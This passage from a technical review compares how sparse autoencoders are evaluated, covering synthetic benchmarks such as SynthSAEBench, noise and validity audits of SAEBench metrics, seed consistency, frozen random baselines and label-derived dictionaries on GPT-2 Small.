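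Much of the difference may come from averaging. If the quality of each match varied independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.13 over five image factors but only 0.005 over 4,096 latents. Two autoencoders can therefore have nearly the same MCC even if they recover different features.

The five seeds also use the same planted directions and hierarchy, so the small spread shows only that training gives stable scores on this synthetic model. We would need several synthetic models to know whether the ranking of methods is equally stable.

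### Why the two tests disagree

The two 2026 papers reach different conclusions about which autoencoders recover features best. Their tests differ in many ways:

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Planted features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Average active features | 20 | 34 |
| Relations between features | none | hierarchy and correlations |
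| Frequency of features | equal, or from 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16 | from 1 in 2,000 to 2 in 5 |
| Main recovery score | nearest match | MCC and F1 |
| Best type | TopK | Matryoshka |

The two papers' results conflict on Matryoshka, which did best in one and recovered almost nothing in the simplest test of the other. Their different winners are not a conflict in themselves, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK.

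The hierarchy is one possible reason. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct every input from its first few latents, which favors using them for general features, such as the parent features in SynthSAEBench. This should also reduce feature absorption, in which a latent for "animal", for example, fails to activate on dogs. When the features are independent, nested dictionaries don't have this advantage.

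However, Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench data, and the hierarchy did not rescue Matryoshka. The table gives the mean max cosine similarity:

| Type | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Both studies used the same synthetic model, so the remaining explanations for their different results are training, dictionary size and scoring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on 200 million samples and adjusted several JumpReLU settings for synthetic data. They also added a term to the Matryoshka objective to revive latents that had stopped activating, which improved Matryoshka's scores, especially at low L0. Korznikov and colleagues kept the hyperparameters from their smaller test, so Matryoshka may have done badly for them because it needs more careful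 training.

The scores may not be comparable either. A dictionary of 4,096 directions cannot reach an average nearest match of 0.825 over all 16,384 planted features. Each direction would have to be the nearest match for four features on average, and a direction halfway between four perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each. Korznikov and colleagues must have used a larger dictionary or averaged over the latents instead of the features, but they don't say which. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to train TopK and Matryoshka with equal care and the same dictionary size, and report all three scores for both.

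The amount of overlap may help explain why three types failed so badly in the smaller test. Suppose every active feature has a strength of 1. If we measure the activation along the direction of an inactive feature, the active features produce noise with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of active features}}{\text{number of dimensions}}}$$

This is 0.45 in the smaller test and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. In the smaller test, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features therefore give a reading above 1 on a typical input, so they look at least as strong as the 20 active ones. This hardly ever happens in SynthSAEBench.

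Korznikov and colleagues argue that their test is simplified because its features are independent, and that more realistic data would only be harder. They are probably right that dependence makes the task harder, but SynthSAEBench is easier in terms of overlap, so it is not simply a harder version of their test.

Changing the data can also change the ranking within SynthSAEBench. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of the features vary much more, the standard autoencoder with a simple penalty on the latents' sizes had the best MCC, although they describe Matryoshka's lead in MCC and F1 as stable across all their variations. MCC rose and F1 fell for every type of autoencoder, probably because strong activations make a direction easier to learn while weak ones are hard to tell from noise. A researcher could so reach a different conclusion by changing one setting of the generator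 or choosing another score.

### Does SynthSAEBench predict results on real models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to real language models because it reproduces five known findings. Two of these would probably appear in almost any synthetic test, namely that classifiers trained with labels do better than autoencoders trained without them, and that allowing more latents to be active raises recall but lowers precision. A third, that JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well, is fairly weak evidence because it is a null result.

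The other two findings are more informative because they concern rankings. On both SynthSAEBench and SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders trained on real language models, Matryoshka does well despite poor reconstruction and Matching Pursuit does poorly despite good reconstruction.

This agreement supports the benchmark but is not a strong test of transfer. Researchers knew these findings before the benchmark existed, and its designers had to choose many settings for its generator. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also criticise the SAEBench scores as noisy, so agreement with them is limited evidence. A more convincing test would use SynthSAEBench to predict which new changes will help, then try them on a real model. The changes that Claude found would be good candidates, but at the time of the discussion nobody had yet applied the new autoencoder to a language model.

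In the benchmark's documentation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the more modest claim that SynthSAEBench complements tests on real models. They argue that failure on such favourable data predicts failure on real models, which is sensible if the synthetic data is easier than real activations in every way that matters. It is easier in one important way, since every feature really is a single direction.

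SynthSAEBench may also be harder than a large language model because its planted directions overlap more. The most similar pairs have an average cosine similarity of about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that this is substantially more overlap than trillions of random directions would have in a modern language model, which has many more dimensions. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for the test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Failure on SynthSAEBench is therefore a reason to doubt an autoencoder, but the overlap could be the cause, and the autoencoder could still do better on a large model.

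Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training, not the hypothesis that language models represent concepts as directions. Their results show that current autoencoders would have problems even if the hypothesis were true. But they cannot show that the hypothesis is true, because the synthetic data assumes it. The paper acknowledges that real activations could cause further problems that no one has thought to include in the synthetic data.

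Success on synthetic data does not reliably predict success on real models. Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's strong recovery of planted features an artefact of their simplified setup, because on a real language model TopK hardly outperformed versions of itself with partly random, frozen weights. The real model's true features are unknown, so that comparison uses indirect scores, and TopK might recover the features better than those scores suggest.

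### Known concepts in a real language model

A compromise is to use real language models but control the text. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,884 sentences from templates and labelled each one for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could set how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

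Their MCC compares the activity of latents with the labels, because the true directions in these models are unknown. Probes trained with labels did considerably better than any autoencoder. Most methods, including the probes, got worse once the correlation between two concepts exceeded about 0.5. Only the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from the differences between paired texts, kept about the same MCC until the two concepts always occurred together. This resembles the image results, where training on pairs of images that differed in one factor let models separate strongly correlated factors.

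Mueller and colleagues also used DCI scores. Disentanglement was high, meaning that most latents reflected only one concept, but completeness was low because each concept was spread over many latents. Classifiers kept improving noticeably until they could use at least ten latents for a concept.

Low completeness may not be a fault of the autoencoders. A concept such as "science" covers sentences about scientists, theories, evidence and experiments, and the language model may well represent these separately. The labels would then be broader than the model's own features. Mueller and colleagues likewise suggest that some concepts may need more than one dimension. With planted features, the experimenter can tell whether the autoencoder is at fault, because the experimenter decides how many directions there are.

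The last experiment tested whether changing a concept's latent would change the concept. For each concept, the researchers picked the latent with the largest estimated effect on the output, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used probes to measure how all the concepts changed. Their selectivity score divides the intended change by the sum of the changes in unrelated concepts. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of twelve cases. At 0.25, the unwanted changes add up to four times the intended one, spread over seven or more other concept values.

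Such a large intervention may have caused some of the side effects by pushing the activations far outside their usual range. Correlations in the training text do not seem to be the main cause, since the side effects were about as common when two concepts had a correlation of 0.1 as when it was 0.9. The side effects occurred despite high disentanglement scores. Those scores measure which concepts a latent responds to, and a latent that responds to a single concept in the input can still affect several others in the output.

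## Seeds and random baselines on real language models

On a real language model, researchers have no planted features to score a sparse autoencoder against, but they can still make weaker checks. Scoring the same autoencoder twice should give about the same result. If two autoencoders differ in quality, their scores should differ by more than the noise. A fully trained autoencoder should clearly beat a deliberately weakened one, such as one with directions fixed at random values. A score that fails these checks isn't very useful, but a score can pass all of them even if the autoencoder has learned the wrong features.

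Chanin audited six of the tests in SAEBench:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | how well a simple classifier detects a concept, such as a profession, from only $k$ latents (5 datasets) |
| sae-probes | the same, with 113 datasets and a more carefully tuned classifier |
| Autointerp | whether one language model can describe a latent well enough for another to predict when it is active |
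| RAVEL | whether changing latents alters one fact about a city, such as its country, and leaves its other facts alone |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | whether removing the $N$ latents most important for one profession harms the classifier for that profession more than the others |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | whether removing $N$ latents linked to gender repairs a profession classifier that learned from data in which gender and profession always went together |

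### Three sources of noise

The word "seed" can mean two things here. An evaluation seed determines choices such as which examples and latents a test uses, while the autoencoder stays the same. A training seed determines the autoencoder's initial weights, so changing it produces a different autoencoder. Scores also vary between checkpoints, which are copies of one autoencoder saved at different points in a training run.

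The 2019 image study varied the training seed, so the 41% of variance that method and strength did not explain includes variation between separately trained models. It also includes any evaluation and checkpoint noise, which the study did not separate out. Evaluation noise was probably a small part, since the longer 2020 study found similar rankings when it computed the scores twice.

### One autoencoder, scored five times

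To isolate evaluation noise, Chanin took a published autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, and ran each test on it with five evaluation seeds. These are some of the results:

| Score | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
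| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.3% | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is for comparing two autoencoders evaluated once each. If one evaluation has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, a 95% test requires a difference of about $2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} = 3.93\,s$.

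The variation ranges from 0.2% to 23% in the audit's main table, and it reaches 39% at TPP's standard setting of $N=10$. The TPP percentages are high partly because the TPP scores are close to zero. In absolute terms, TPP with $N=50$ is about as noisy as SCR with $N=500$. Three other published autoencoders, including ones for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B, showed a similar pattern.

RAVEL's disentanglement score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving other facts. Each part varies by almost 0.02 between seeds, but the average varies by only 0.001, so a seed that raises one part must lower the other by nearly the same amount.

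### Telling autoencoders apart

A test must distinguish between autoencoders as well as have low noise, since one that gave every autoencoder the same score would have no noise at all. Chanin trained four clearly different autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents. For each metric, he divided the spread between their average scores by the variation between checkpoints. This ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, 1.8 for autointerp, and 1.0 for the part of RAVEL that measures the intended change.

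TPP and SCR had a more basic problem, because with $N=500$ both scores fell during training for all four autoencoders, so a barely trained autoencoder would score better than a finished one. SCR fell even at $N=10$ for the two BatchTopK autoencoders. TPP rose during training with $N=10$ and fell with $N=500$ on the same autoencoders, so at most one of these settings can be tracking their overall quality. This holds even though more training might make some aspect of an autoencoder worse, for instance by increasing feature absorption.

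Researchers more often compare variants of one design. For this case, Chanin trained four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, with three training seeds per variant. He then split the variance of 34 scores into differences between variants, between training seeds and between checkpoints. The share due to the variants is

$$\frac{V_{\mathrm{variant}}}{V_{\mathrm{variant}} + V_{\mathrm{seed}} + V_{\mathrm{checkpoint}}}$$

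Some of the results are:

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents in use | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| TPP, $N=100$ | 3% | 8% | 89% |

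In simulations of pure noise, the variants' share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only 7 of the 34 scores exceeded 20%: three measures of reconstruction, the share of latents in use, sae-probes with $k=1$ and $k=5$, and RAVEL disentanglement. Another 12 fell between 10% and 20%, which Chanin treats as weak evidence.

The count of seven is approximate. The simulation assumes that noise is independent across checkpoints, but a lucky training seed can raise every checkpoint in its run. For RAVEL disentanglement, we can instead use an analysis of variance to compare the differences between variants with the differences between seeds. The published shares give an F statistic below 3, but significance at the 5% level requires about 4.1. For other scores, the threshold may be too strict, because Chanin's checkpoint noise includes real improvement during training.

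For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with $N=10$, the best of the four variants was different for each of the three training seeds. Random picks would all differ with probability $(4 \times 3 \times 2)/4^3 = 37.5\%$, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin therefore uses this result only as an illustration.

The scores also ranked the autoencoders differently. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four clearly different autoencoders and 0.08 for the four similar ones. This may be partly because the similar variants are equally good at most of what the tests measure, in which case no score could rank them reliably. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order for all three seeds, but we can't infer from that whether their features differ in quality.

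These shares are not directly comparable with those from the image study. Locatello and colleagues compared six methods over wide ranges of regularisation strength, whereas Chanin deliberately chose similar variants, which leaves less variance for the choice of variant to explain.

### Checking the tests on planted features

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin checked sparse probing, TPP and SCR by building synthetic versions of them and training 35 autoencoders of five types on SynthSAEBench. The synthetic TPP, for example, replaces four professions with four planted features that share a parent. Autointerp and RAVEL need real text, so he could not check them this way.

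Chanin assumed that each autoencoder, with its 4,096 latents, would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent planted features. Tasks about rarer features served as a negative control, because a good test should not follow the autoencoder's quality there. The table shows the rank correlation of TPP and SCR with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

| Test | $N=10$ | $N=100$ | $N=500$ |
|---|---|---|---|
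| TPP, frequent features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its standard setting of $N=10$, TPP did not correlate with recovery of the features it was supposed to test, and it tracked MCC better on the control. A larger $N$ improves the correlation, but at those settings TPP fell during training on the real model.

With $N=10$, the artificial autoencoder built from the planted directions scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones, though SCR otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. With $N=500$, better autoencoders tended to score lower. Chanin reports that SCR's correlation with MCC at $N=10$ ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across altered versions of the synthetic data. That evidence is weaker because each version had only five trained autoencoders, and the rank correlation of five unrelated pairs has a standard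 deviation of 0.5.

Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving frequent features. However, it doesn't distinguish well between good autoencoders. With $k=16$, nearly all of them detected single frequent features with more than 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin recommends avoiding TPP and SCR and considers sae-probes the most reliable test. Another of his experiments shows what this advice leaves uncovered. He shuffled the decoder directions of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent kept its activity but got another latent's direction:

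| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp did not detect the damage because they use only the encoder, so they can show that a latent is active at the right times but not that its direction is right. If researchers drop TPP and SCR, RAVEL is the only one of the six tests that still checks the directions.

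The last column comes from an autoencoder with random weights and a threshold chosen to match the original's L0. Its probing accuracy is about 0.74, much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a casual reader might take it for a weak but meaningful autoencoder. Any useful comparison therefore has to use about 0.74 as the baseline.

### Do two training runs learn the same features?

The audit concerns scores, which can stay the same while the features behind them change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their training seed. According to Chanin's summary, the runs shared only about 30% of their features.

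Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should aim for agreement between runs and report it. They measure it by computing MCC between two learned dictionaries, which requires no planted features and works on any language model. Nelson and colleagues similarly call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" requirement. They argue that if two runs produce different mechanisms for the same model, they cannot both be right, and that methods for monitoring or steering a model depend on identifying its concepts.

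Nelson and colleagues report that Song and colleagues found the dictionaries of TopK autoencoders to be fairly stable. This seems to conflict with the 30% figure, but part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a count. Suppose 30% of matched directions are identical in two runs and the other 70% have a cosine similarity of 0.73. The average similarity is then 0.81, but with a cut-off of 0.8, only 30% of the features count as shared. Nelson and colleagues also found that stability depended heavily on training details.

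As in Nelson and colleagues' synthetic test, runs with similar dictionaries can still activate different latents. On Pythia-160M, their standard TopK autoencoders had a dictionary similarity of 0.813, but the sets of latents active on the same input had an overlap of only 0.398, or roughly 23 shared latents out of 40. Allowing latents to be negative raised the similarity to 0.873 and the overlap to 0.631, or about 31 out of 40. Sparse probing accuracy barely changed, from 0.909 to 0.906, so a researcher who reports only that score would miss a large difference in how repeatable the latents are.

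The main objection to the case for consistency is that consistent features can still be wrong, as in the "animal" and "dog" example. Researchers could even get perfect consistency without training the dictionary at all, by starting every run from the same random directions and never changing them. A consistency score therefore needs a second check that such a dictionary would fail.

Inconsistent features are not necessarily wrong either. If a language model has many more features than the autoencoder has latents, each run may find a different correct subset. Two runs that each found a random 30% of the true features would share about 30% of their dictionaries, even if every feature were correct. In practice, both runs would probably find the more frequent features, which would raise the overlap. Low agreement shows that a single run gives an incomplete list, so a feature's absence from one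 dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a crippled autoencoder could match a fully trained one. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
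- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiment trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of text. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, measured by RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They suspect that much of ordinary training consists of small adjustments to random directions. In one run, most of the improvement in reconstruction came in the first 5% of training, when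 most directions had barely moved.

The headline figures come from more than one baseline. The 0.69 on probing is from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 on editing is from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing. None of the three baselines matched full training on every measure. The frozen decoder's directions also contained some information about real activations, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance.

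The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $\mathbf{d}_0$ has the form

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_0$ that training can choose freely. In the 2,304 dimensions of these activations, nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_0$, so a soft-frozen direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an exact match with a given feature is practically zero. This is correct, but a latent may not need an exact match to be useful for editing.

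They also tried stricter limits, which let us see what happens as the learned part shrinks. The second column is calculated from the limit, and the other scores are theirs for BatchTopK autoencoders:

| Required similarity to the random start | Possible similarity to a feature | Explained variance | Probing, $k=1$ | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (full training) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
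| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | about 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe the probing and editing scores as largely stable across the limits from 0.80 to 0.95. When the frozen decoder is included, the editing scores look less stable, falling from 0.728 to 0.562 as the learned part disappears. This suggests that learned directions matter for editing, although a fairly small learned part is enough. Probing shows no such trend, as we would expect, because it uses only the encoder, which was trained in every row.

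Editing scores also need to be compared with the score for doing nothing. RAVEL averages success at changing one fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5. Fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 at a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and 0.53 on Llama-3-8B. The baselines came close in those cases mainly because the fully trained autoencoders hardly worked either.

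The results of statistical tests over three seeds are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With so few seeds, a non-significant difference does not show that the two versions are equally good. The probing gap of 0.03 is also slightly below the smallest difference that Chanin considers reliable for a single pair of evaluations with one latent. The safest conclusion is that this test is too coarse to distinguish the two versions.

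Korznikov and colleagues discuss the objection that autoencoders may represent a concept by a group of latents rather than by one. They tested this by letting the classifier use five latents. The score was 0.849 with full training and 0.797 with a frozen decoder, a larger gap than with one latent. They still consider the gap small, and point out that researchers usually label and manipulate latents one at a time, so evidence for useful groups would not justify that practice.

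Chanin's autoencoder with random weights, whose encoder and decoder were both untrained, did clearly worse than the original on every test with a reasonably stable score. The frozen baselines did better partly because half of each one could still learn. Together, the two experiments suggest that the scores respond to training, but that an autoencoder can get most of the way to a good score without learning the directions researchers want to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. They recommend training the same baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap for each test separately.

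### Dictionaries computed from labels

Random baselines show how well an autoencoder can score with very little learning. It also helps to know how well a good dictionary could score. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built such a dictionary from labels for a task that GPT-2 Small performs. The task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna".

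Earlier research had found which parts of the model solve this task and what information they use: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and the order of the two. Labels based on this information are less arbitrary than usual, because there is evidence that the model relies on it.

The labelled dictionary has one direction for each value of each quantity. The direction for "the recipient is Anna" is the average activation over sentences with that recipient, minus the average over all sentences:

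$$\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{Anna}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a} \mid \text{recipient is Anna}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}]$$

To change the recipient from Anna to Maria, the experimenters subtract $\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{Anna}}$ from the activation and add $\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{Maria}}$. They then compare the model's next word with the word it produces when they insert the activation from a sentence that contains Maria. The edit succeeds if the two words match.

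Makelov and colleagues made the same edits with sparse autoencoders by removing or adding at most two latents in total. They did not require a latent to match exactly one label. In one version of the test, they searched for the latents that best produced each edit, regardless of what they seemed to represent, so an autoencoder could do well with different but equally useful features.

With this freedom, an autoencoder could make every edit perfectly without separating the three quantities. It would only need a separate latent for every combination of two names and an order, so that each edit swaps one latent for another. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because a good edit changes the answer while removing little.

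Standard autoencoders with a sparsity penalty did markedly worse than the labelled dictionary. Two newer types, TopK and gated autoencoders, came close to it. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. An autoencoder with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse. This result predates *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and agrees with its editing scores for fully frozen decoders. Learned directions appear to matter when a test uses them to change the model's behaviour.

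The good results came under favourable conditions. Makelov and colleagues trained these autoencoders on sentences from the task and set TopK to three active latents because the labelled dictionary also uses three. Standard autoencoders trained on general web text were worse at editing than those trained on task sentences, and their reconstructions preserved less of the information the model needs to solve the task.

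The labelled dictionary also doesn't fully replace planted features. It contains only the quantities that the researchers thought to label, and an autoencoder might split the activations in another way that the model uses too. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences follow rigid templates and that finding suitable labels takes a lot of work for each new task. For open-ended text, where nobody has a list of the relevant quantities, they suggest starting with methods that automatically generate directions for many concepts.
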